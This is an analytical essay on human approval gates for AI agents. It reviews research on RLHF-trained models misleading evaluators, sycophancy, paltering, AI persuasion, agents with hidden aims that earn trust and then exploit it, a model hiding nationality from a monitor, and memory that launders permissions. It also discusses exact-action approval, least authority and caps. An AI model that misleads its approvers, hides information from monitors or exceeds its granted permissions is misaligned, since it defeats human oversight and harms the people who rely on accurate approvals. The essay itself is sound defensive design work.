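The formula also implies that more capable models gain less from making their errors convincing, because the reward for doing so is proportional to $1-q$. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same ten points of plausibility add only half a point of approval. But this is an average, and a model that is right on nearly all its tasks may still be wrong most of the time on the hardest ones.

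Both theory and evidence support this kind of drift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in people's preferences passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour, in this case as a tendency to agree with the user. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted also became more common. One was paltering, or misleading somebody with true statements. The operations agent would be paltering if it reported the refused write and deliberately left out that afternoon's change to the settings.

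### A disputed experiment on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the mechanism on people. They trained two small models with RLHF. One answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

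For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and one based on general preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators approved a wrong output, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

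| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in approval of wrong outputs as "24.1%" and "18.3%". These are percentage points, so reading them as relative increases understates the change. In relative terms, wrong outputs became roughly 60% more likely to win approval in both cases. Overall approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 points, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they hadn't become less diligent. The reading model had learned to invent better evidence and contradict itself less, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

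However, the training setup had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the passage. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases was too little to determine the right answer. Training therefore couldn't teach it to answer those questions correctly and could do little except make its answers sound more convincing.

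Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer base model that could fit it in context, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original setup. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the model or prompt must have mattered too. They did not repeat the human evaluation. They found a milder fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

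The original researchers reply in the forum version of the critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They say that they built the flawed supervision on purpose, because real judges don't have time to check long articles either, and that they never rewarded the model for deceiving people. They add that many companies without the largest labs' computing budgets also cut their training texts short. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

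The two omissions matter differently for approval gates. Hiding the passage from the reward model is realistic enough, because an engineer who decides on the basis of three sentences is in much the same position. But the operations agent has read the logs and can often win approval by being right. The experiment is therefore better evidence about requests for which the agent has no good solution than about its requests in general, and a more capable agent should make fewer requests of that kind.

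### Explanations attached to wrong answers

A more recent experiment separated the persuasive effect of an explanation from its usefulness. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each of them eight answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from the language model DeepSeek R1, and half were wrong. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of five groups saw the answers in a different form:

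| What accompanied the answer | Answers judged correct | Share of those that were wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it was correct | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
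| The full reasoning text | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The argument for correctness comes closest to what a proposer writes, since a model produced it to defend whatever answer it was given. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and of right answers by 13.6 points. In the table, people who saw only the answer were the least accurate, and the answers they accepted were the most likely to be wrong. These results are more favorable to the explanations than the summary by Palod and colleagues, who say that such explanations persuade without informing.

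People shown arguments on both sides did best at rejecting wrong answers. Their overall accuracy only matched that of people shown the full reasoning, who accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones. An approver guarding a finance archive would normally prefer the two-sided version, since approving a wrong proposal does more harm than rejecting a right one. Palod and colleagues' figures show that both the two-sided version and the summary helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though they credit only the two-sided version, which had the larger effect. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point gap between two groups could easily be due to chance.

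Participants who read the full reasoning were less accurate when they found it helpful. In those cases they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time and were accurate 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. An operator who asks approvers whether the agent's explanations are useful may therefore be measuring how convincing the explanations are.

Longer explanations don't always win more agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people real code changes with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each one. Participants trusted the AI most when it added explanations inside the code to its list of comments, but they followed its recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when they saw only the comments. Perhaps the extra detail gave them more to question.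 The AI was reviewing other people's code rather than seeking approval for its own, and participants who agreed with it were not necessarily right.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to win them over to a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Model size mattered less than several other things:

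| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
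| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims accurate instead of 78% |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | +0.4 | Not reported |

The first row comes closest to a direct answer about capability. With later training held constant, a larger model persuaded people more and also told them fewer falsehoods. Among commercial models, each with its developer's own later training, size had no reliable effect on persuasion. Training for persuasion could also make up for smaller size. With the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

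The number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation explained an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasion across all the conditions tested. Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose, but the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A proposer's request full of true but loosely relevant facts could therefore persuade an approver as well as a dishonest one.

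The following year, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the same group (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against people who are good at persuading. The most successful humans could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
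| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead depended on speed and volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater typed about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Readers seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the reader's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

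### From political opinions to approvals

An average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale doesn't mean approvers would approve 13% more harmful requests. Participants in these studies can change their minds about housing policy without consequences, but the log records the engineer's name with the approval. The engineer can also check some claims, such as whether the write failed. And political positions don't have correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether AI gains more when it argues for something wrong.

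The format also differs. Conversations in the 2026 studies lasted a median of 14 minutes or less, far longer than most people spend on a permission prompt. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so a written request probably has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The operations agent's three sentences leave even less room for the many claims that gave AI its lead. An agent that can answer the engineer's follow-up questions at length is closer to what the experiments tested.

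Political persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers no protection at an approval gate, because the executor acts as soon as the engineer approves.

The 2026 work also included one test of behaviour. After talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Earlier research had found that effects on opinion and on behaviour can be unrelated, so this result strengthens the case that AI can get people to act. However, giving part of a pound to a well-known charity is easy to agree to, and these people, unlike approvers, had not been hired to turn down bad requests.

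The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to approval gates. The ranking of causes might, because it depends less on the subject matter. If so, an operator should worry more about how a developer trained an agent, and how much the agent is allowed to write to the approver, than about the model's size.

### Persuasion and justified deference

Some people who expect AI to surpass humans at mathematics and programming don't expect it to do so as soon at persuasion. One argument is that humans evolved to persuade one another and to resist persuasion, so the best human persuaders may already be near the limit, while human arithmetic is far from it. Another is that AI gets feedback on persuasion more slowly. Tests can check a program in seconds, but an AI has to talk to a great many people to learn what persuades them.

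The persuasion experiments weaken both arguments but do not refute them. Champion debaters lost to general-purpose models that were prompted but given no special training in the study. The 2025 reward model was trained on about 56,000 conversations, a small number for a company with a popular chatbot. But the AI's lead was only a few points and disappeared at human typing speed, which is far from an ability to talk anyone into anything.

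A small advantage in persuasion could be enough to win approval if the proposer can keep asking. Suppose an approver would accept a particular harmful request 5% of the time, and the agent submits it 20 times. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If better wording raises the acceptance rate to 10%, the chance becomes 88%. In practice, an approver would remember some earlier refusals, and an approval gate that displayed them would make repeated attempts much less useful.

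The more serious possibility may have little to do with eloquence. An approver who works with an agent that is nearly always right has good reason to go along with it. Suppose the engineer judges requests correctly 80% of the time and the agent 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and safe and unsafe requests are equally common. When the agent calls a request safe and the engineer disagrees, the agent is right in

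$$\frac{0.95\times 0.20}{0.95\times 0.20+0.05\times 0.80}\approx 83\%$$

of cases. An engineer who requires 90% confidence should still refuse. If the agent improves to 99%, it is right in 96% of such disagreements, and the same engineer should now give way. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority moves to the better-informed party while the approver does nothing wrong.

When an approver trusts a more capable agent, they may catch a smaller share of its errors but still approve fewer wrong proposals, which is a good outcome up to a point. If 20 of an agent's 100 proposals are wrong and the approver accepts 40% of those, 8 wrong proposals are approved. If a better agent makes only 5 wrong proposals in 100 and a trusting approver accepts 80% of them, 4 are approved.

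Those figures rest on the assumption that the agent's mistakes are accidents. An agent with aims of its own could get every routine request right until it made a wrong one that served those aims, and the approver, having good reason to trust it, would approve that one too. The approver can't rule this out from the agent's record, because until then it would look the same as the record of an agent without such aims.

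An AI that summarizes the documents, drafts the objections and reports what colleagues think, as well as making the proposal, can influence the evidence that might have prompted the approver to take a second look. Optimists point out that leaders have always relied on technical advisers who exaggerate the importance of their own field, and that institutions have coped, but those advisers rarely control what a leader hears from everyone else. How much this difference matters depends on whether the approver still has a source of information that doesn't pass through the same system.

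### Rewarding one step at a time

Patient strategies of this kind, such as earning trust now to spend it later, pay off only over several steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that stops rewarding them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose its action at step $i$ so as to maximize the reward for that step plus all expected later rewards:

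$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA keeps only the current step:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}.$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

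Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent that noticed the wrong billing setting at noon gets a reward of 0.9 for reporting it at once and nothing afterward. If it waits, it gets only 0.2 at noon, but it gets 1.0 later for a request made just before the deadline, which the engineer can hardly refuse. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the total for waiting is nearly 1.2, so ordinary training reinforces waiting. MONA counts only the reward at noon, so it reinforces reporting.

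The experiments used simple tasks with the same structure. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose while its programs got worse. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower score but better programs. In another task, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. After ordinary training, it hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, it stopped doing so.

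The protection depends on how the overseer forms the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval of the rewritten application on the loan decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The agent learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the problem came back. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer, not how well it later worked.

Under that requirement, persuasion within a single step is still fully rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards, but does have an incentive to influence the approval of the current step, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They give sycophancy as an example of a problem MONA can't solve. They also note that exploitation within the step can become more likely if the agent explains its action before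 the overseer rates it. At an approval gate, the proposer normally does explain its action before the approver decides.

MONA removes a reward for scheming over several steps, but a model that acquired long-term aims elsewhere in its training could still pursue them. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For the engineer, one folder for one night might be small enough, but write access to ten years of invoices probably isn't.

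## Tying an approval to one exact action

An overseer can judge a step only if the step on the screen is the one that will run, and many approval gates don't guarantee this. MITRE's *Action Spoofing*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes attacks that disguise one action as another so that a user starts something they did not intend. In the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the signers saw something other than what they signed. An AI proposer can cause the same mistake without an attacker, for example when its summary mentions one folder but the attached command opens the whole archive.

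To tie an approval to one exact action, a gate must ensure that the approver sees, the record contains and the executor carries out the same action. This can keep the approver from misunderstanding the action, but the approver may still misjudge it.

### Precedents in signatures and payments

Cryptographers encountered this problem with digital signatures. A signature covers a string of bits, so it remains mathematically valid even if the signer's screen showed a different document. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) for the missing property. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* explains that the text on the signer's screen must be authentic, and that signing must be possible only if nobody has tampered with the document.

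Signing systems often lack this property because it is inconvenient. In Estonia, where people sign documents online with their national ID cards, the signer signs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document. The service provider supplies this hash instead of displaying the document securely on the signer's own device. Nobody can recover a document from its hash, so the signer has to trust the provider. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* calls this "blind signing" and proposes two ways to end it.

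*Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues) calls the slogan "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits, only one of their possible representations. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh) adds that a signature is only as secure as the device that displays and signs the document, which the signer may not control. Both points apply to approval gates. Software has to turn an action into words, and the approver depends completely on that software, so it is very important that the proposer neither writes nor runs it.

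EU payment law contains a stricter and more practical version. As the European Banking Authority summarizes it, the second payment services directive requires banks to link a customer's authentication for a remote electronic payment to a specific amount and payee, which is called *dynamic linking*. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and payee, make the authentication code specific to both, and accept the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to. If a customer approves a €40 payment to a bookshop, the code cannot be used to pay €400 or to pay anyone else.

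Tying an approval to one exact action suits payments because two values capture nearly everything a payer cares about. Describing an access grant takes four or five values, and describing a code change may take thousands.

### Building an exact gate

An exact gate starts with a *trusted display*, a part of the screen that the proposer cannot write to. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built one for AI agents that operate a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, ordinary code reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself and shows them in the browser's own interface, which neither the web page nor the model can alter. The default answer is no. A conventional confirmation prompt describes the action using the model's text or a label on the page, both of which an attacker can influence.

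The gate must then tie the approval to what the approver saw. Just before the browser submits the form, Irshad and colleagues' software rereads the recipient and amount and stops if either differs from the approved values. Without this second check, the action could change after the approver had seen accurate details and made an informed decision to approve it.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, describes a more general method. The document is an individual's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and has no official standing. In Schrock's design, software writes the proposed action in a fixed format, so that the same action always produces the same bytes, and computes a hash $H(a)$ of the action $a$. The approver signs this hash together with an expiry time, a random number and the version of the policy that applies, using a key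 that the company running the approval service does not hold. The executor should then carry out an action $a'$ at time $t$ only if

$$H(a')=H(a),\qquad t<t_{\text{expiry}},\qquad \text{and nobody has used this approval before.}$$

Changing a single digit of the action changes its hash, so any change requires a fresh request. The expiry time, 15 minutes after issue in Schrock's example, keeps an agent from saving approvals until circumstances have changed. The last condition, single use, prevents it from making the same payment ten times on one approval. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its gate checks that every permission involved refers to the same action, then marks the permission as used in a ledger before anything runs. Single use depends on a shared ledger like this because, as Schrock points out, a signed receipt can't prove that no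 other executor has already acted on it.

The draft also separates the action from the agent's argument for it. The approver's software must build the display from the action itself, never from a description that arrives with it. The agent may attach a reason of up to 280 characters. The approver's signature covers that reason too, so an investigator can later see what the agent told the approver, which the log in the billing example did not show.

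An approval in this form works much like one of Hardy's tokens, since it designates an action and authorizes only that action. The engineer's click no longer draws on every right the administrator's account has, but the agent still chose the action.

Irshad and colleagues tested their card in 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with five language models operating the browser:

| Confirmation step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
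|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt, worded from the page's labels | 72% | 77% |
| Card built from the pending action | 0% | 78% |

A fixed rule took the place of a human approver, and with the card it refused every action marked as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the card marked or stopped every attack that reached it, but it is little evidence of how often a busy person would heed the warning. The 72% is also partly a result of the design, because the simulated approver believed any harmless-looking label. The comparison is still useful because it shows that an ordinary prompt gave even an attentive approver almost no information on which to base a decision.

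Exact approvals also require a separate prompt for each action, and people become less attentive as prompts accumulate. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tend towards one of two extremes, either prompting the user constantly or letting a model review the actions with little transparency or user control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve any of them in advance.

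The payments industry is already loosening the link between an approval and one exact action for AI agents. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, a shopping agent assembles a "mandate" that describes the purchase, the user signs it on a trusted display, and conventional code rather than a model does the checking. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, explains that a mandate starts as "open", with only constraints such as a budget, and becomes "closed" when it refers to one amount and one finalized checkout. A user who signs a closed mandate has approved an exact action, as under dynamic linking. But Google has added payments with no human present, so that an agent can do things such as buy tickets the moment they go on sale. In that case, the user approves a set of possible purchases in advance, and the agent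 picks one.

### Who keeps the record of approvals

An exact approval loses its value if the agent later remembers it as a broader one. Agents that work for weeks can't keep every message in view, so they store summaries, including some of what people have permitted. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested how well such summaries preserve permissions. They mention an email agent whose owner had told it to ask before acting, but which lost that instruction when its software condensed the conversation. The agent deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review.

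In the experiments, one language model read an organization's messages in batches and updated a memory after each batch. A second model received a request and the memory, without the original messages, and decided whether to act. A hidden program tracked what people had authorized. In one case, a manager let a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrowed this to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model copied that category into the permission, and the second ordered $6,000 of refreshments that nobody had approved.

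Seven models wrote memories for tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When they updated structured records batch by batch, the memory wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of the unauthorized requests. Given a memory with this error, the acting model went ahead with the request in 99.0% of trials. With the memory corrected and everything else unchanged, it went ahead in 1 of 390 trials.

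Cerruti and colleagues also fed the agent's own log back into the memory. Over three rounds, the writing models created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's log, compared with 4 in a control group that received neutral messages. An agent's note that it had placed an order, or even that it had declined one, could turn into a permission. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the share of legitimate requests the agent carried out was 14.3 points lower than in the control group. The cases are synthetic, so the rates may be quite different in real companies.

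The title's "laundering" differs from laundering an action through a misinformed approver, because here no approver answers. But the two can combine at an approval gate. If an agent's memory has changed "one folder until morning" to "billing may write to the archive", the agent may honestly claim in its next request that the engineer has already agreed to the broader permission.

Telling the writing model to record only permissions from authorized people reduced unauthorized actions in procurement and finance but nearly doubled them in cybersecurity, from 10.5% to 20.4%. Deleting any permission with a doubtful source cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rebuilding the memory from the original messages after every third batch worked better. On average, unauthorized actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3% and legitimate ones rose slightly,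 although the writing model had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit faded when more updates followed the last rebuild.

For approval gates, these results support the rule that the proposer must not keep the record of approvals. The gate should write the record, and the executor should check it directly rather than ask the agent. The executor can then treat whatever the agent remembers about past approvals as only part of the agent's argument. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a suitable arrangement, in which a separate approval application holds the credentials that release a paused workflow. A log records the reviewer, the operation, the decision and the times. If nobody answers in time, the system normally blocks the operation.

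### The billing request at an exact gate

Suppose the company in the running example installs such a gate. When the operations agent asks for access to the finance archive, the engineer's screen shows this above the agent's three sentences:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Change | Grant write access |
| To | Billing service account |
| On | Entire finance archive, all ten years |
| Until | No end date |
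| Requested by | Operations agent |
| This approval | Valid once, for 15 minutes |

The permission system's own code fills in these fields, and the agent's explanation appears below them, marked as the agent's. An engineer who reads "entire" and "no end date" will probably refuse, even if the explanation mentions only one folder. If the agent then asks for that one folder until six in the morning, that is a new request with a new hash. The permission system compares the hash again before it changes anything. If the agent claims next month that the engineer already approved this, the permission system can show the old approval with its folder and end time.

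The gate thus handles the false summary well, but it does nothing about the agent that leaves out that afternoon's change to the job's settings, because every field on the screen would still be accurate. The risk warning on Irshad and colleagues' card wouldn't help either. It appears when the user's instruction did not name the recipient or the amount, or did not ask for any such action. The engineer on call gave the agent no instruction that night, so every request, including the sound ones, would carry the warning.

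### Exact displays that nobody can judge

Suppose the agent proposes a 10,000-line change to the billing software. A gate can display every line, bind the approval to those lines and keep anything else out of production. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, the engineer would need 25 hours to read them. The signature is valid whether or not the engineer reads them, and Schrock's draft states that a receipt does not establish comprehension.

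Dynamic linking has the same difficulty with batches of payments. For a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. No payer will check them all. The wording quoted in that question also doesn't require the code to be specific to how much of the total each payee receives.

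A short request can be just as hard to judge. The command that players of the approval game missed most often has three words, and its effect depends entirely on a script elsewhere in the project. If the gate hashes only the command, the approval remains valid even if somebody rewrites the script before the command runs. A better gate would also hash the script and any code it calls. The engineer would then know that the code had not changed since the approval, but would still have to read it to learn what it does. At the very least, the display should mark the effect as unknown.

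In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved many unsafe requests even when the prompt gave the action's exact details. Most of the unsafe requests broke the user's rules only in combination with earlier steps, so an exact description of the last step could not reveal the problem. Their remedy is a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which files the agent used to make each new file. The monitor classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown, so that an action isn't treated as safe just because evidence is missing.

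The monitor also worked as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Over 120 hostile runs per agent, unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the monitor's records had gaps, however, legitimate task completion fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues warn that approvers who see the monitor's conclusions may trust them too readily, and the team has not yet tested whether people notice when a conclusion is wrong.

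The monitor depends on a rule that somebody wrote in advance, such as "summary totals only". When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's rules, the monitor caught 37.5% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2%. A company could write such a rule for the finance archive by listing the folders that billing may write to. A rule that separates a good 10,000-line change from a bad one is much harder to write.

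## Limiting what a single approval can release

Even if nobody can reliably judge a 10,000-line change, an operator can limit the damage that wrongly approving it could do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle of least authority mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. The limit holds however the approval came about, so even a very persuasive agent that asks for access to one folder gets access only to that folder.

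Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes the term "prescript", which is similar to an approval gate. It is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. They also warn that people make errors when they have to translate what they want into a very different specification language. An engineer who wants billing to run tonight thinks about invoices and folders, but the permission system is configured in terms of roles and service accounts. One way to avoid the translation is to have the act of choosing an object also grant permission to use it.

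### Granting access by choosing

On an ordinary computer, a text editor can open every file its user can open, although it needs only the one the user wants to edit. A safer system starts the editor with access to only its own program files and some scratch space. When the user clicks "Open", the operating system, rather than the editor, shows the list of files and gives the editor a token for the one the user picks. Security engineers call such a picker a *powerbox*. To the user it looks like any other file dialog. When a web page asks for a photo, browsers similarly give it only the file the user picks and don't let it search the disk.

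A powerbox joins designation to authority, as Hardy recommended, and a person does the designating. The program doesn't submit a request, so it has none to argue for. With a confirmation prompt, the program starts the exchange, and the user has to work out why it requests access and whether to grant it. A user who picks a file already knows why the program needs it. Prompts are therefore best kept for cases where the software can't infer permission from what the user is already doing.

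The idea extends beyond files. Attaching a document to an email also gives the recipients access to it. An address book could let a mail program send mail only to the people the user selects, so a worm could not mail itself to every contact. A few programs, such as disk search tools, need access to everything, and the user would have to grant that separately.

If the company in the running example had used a powerbox for the billing job's output folder, the job would have received write access only to the chosen folder. Whoever changed the settings that afternoon would have had to pick the archive through the powerbox. If that person had no right to open the archive, the mistake would have been discovered immediately instead of in the middle of the night. If they did have the right, billing would have run without any request, but the wrong choice would also have taken effect without review.

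A powerbox can't do this when only the agent knows what to choose. On the night of the failure, the engineer doesn't know which folder billing needs, because the agent did the tracing. The engineer could pick the archive in a powerbox, but only because the agent had named it. This will happen often, since people use agents largely to find things they couldn't have named in advance. The powerbox is still somewhat useful because it lets the engineer choose a smaller folder than the agent asked for, which a yes/no prompt doesn't allow.

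### Smaller, shorter and reversible grants

When the engineer does have to answer a request, the gate can limit what a yes releases in several ways:

| Limit | Applied to the billing request | Harm a false approval can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The job may create new files in one folder | Wrong files in that folder |
| Expiry | Access ends at six in the morning | Anything that happens before six |
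| Revocation | The engineer can withdraw access at any time | Anything that happens before somebody notices |
| Staging | New files wait until the engineer accepts them | Errors the engineer overlooks in the staged files |
| Budget | The job may add at most 500 files a night | Up to 500 wrong files |

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, sketches how narrowing permissions could work for AI agents. An agent that has to summarize quarterly reports requests a token that lets it read one folder for five minutes. The server grants only the permissions that the agent requested, the server offers and policy allows. If one of the reports contains a planted instruction to delete files, the agent may try to obey, but the server rejects the call because the agent has no token for deleting. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, it passes on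 a narrower token.

An approval should limit which operations a job can perform as well as which folder it can access. If the billing job can create files but not change existing ones, ten years of closed invoices stay intact even if the engineer mistakenly gives it access to the whole archive.

Here the access itself expires, whereas the 15-minute limit at the exact gate applied only to the approval. A forgotten grant therefore ends without anyone having to revoke it. But a job that does need access every night produces a nightly prompt, which adds to approval fatigue.

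In the revocation scheme Semgrep describes, the engineer gives the job a token for a small program that forwards its requests to the archive, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that revoking access while it is in use is awkward to time. Letting the job finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the data are sensitive, but cutting it off at once may badly disrupt the work. For example, a billing run that stops halfway leaves some customers without invoices. Revocation also can't recover data that somebody has already copied.

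Staging lets the engineer see the result before it takes effect. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for agents that works this way. A command runs immediately, but its changes to files go into a separate layer that other programs on the machine can't act on. The shell then checks the changes against a policy. If they all comply, it applies them. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject all of the command's changes together. Network requests can't be undone, so the shell checks each one before sending it and blocks any that break the policy.

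The policy depends on what the command and the agent have read. For example, an agent that has read an untrusted web page can't overwrite protected files without approval, and confidential data can't go to anyone who has no right to read it. Kim and colleagues compared their shell with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. The shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks, but it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively.

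With staging, the engineer on call would see the invoices the job would add instead of the agent's account of them. The program that emails the folder's contents to customers each night would not pick up the new invoices until the engineer accepted them. A later correction could not undo emails that had already gone out.

### What a cap is worth

Suppose another agent at the company submits 200 payment requests a day, one of them harmful. If the approver refuses 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, an average of 0.864 harmful payments a day get through. When one approval can release up to $1,000,000, the expected loss is up to $864,000 a day. A cap of $5,000 per approval reduces that to at most $4,320 a day.

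To match that without a cap, the approver would have to catch about 99.6% of harmful requests. The testers and Anthropic's automated check together stopped 943 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and even that rate would leave an expected loss of about $104,000 a day. Setting a cap is also much easier than making an approver vigilant. But with a cap, real invoices above $5,000 need another route, such as a slower review by two people, and that route needs its own defences.

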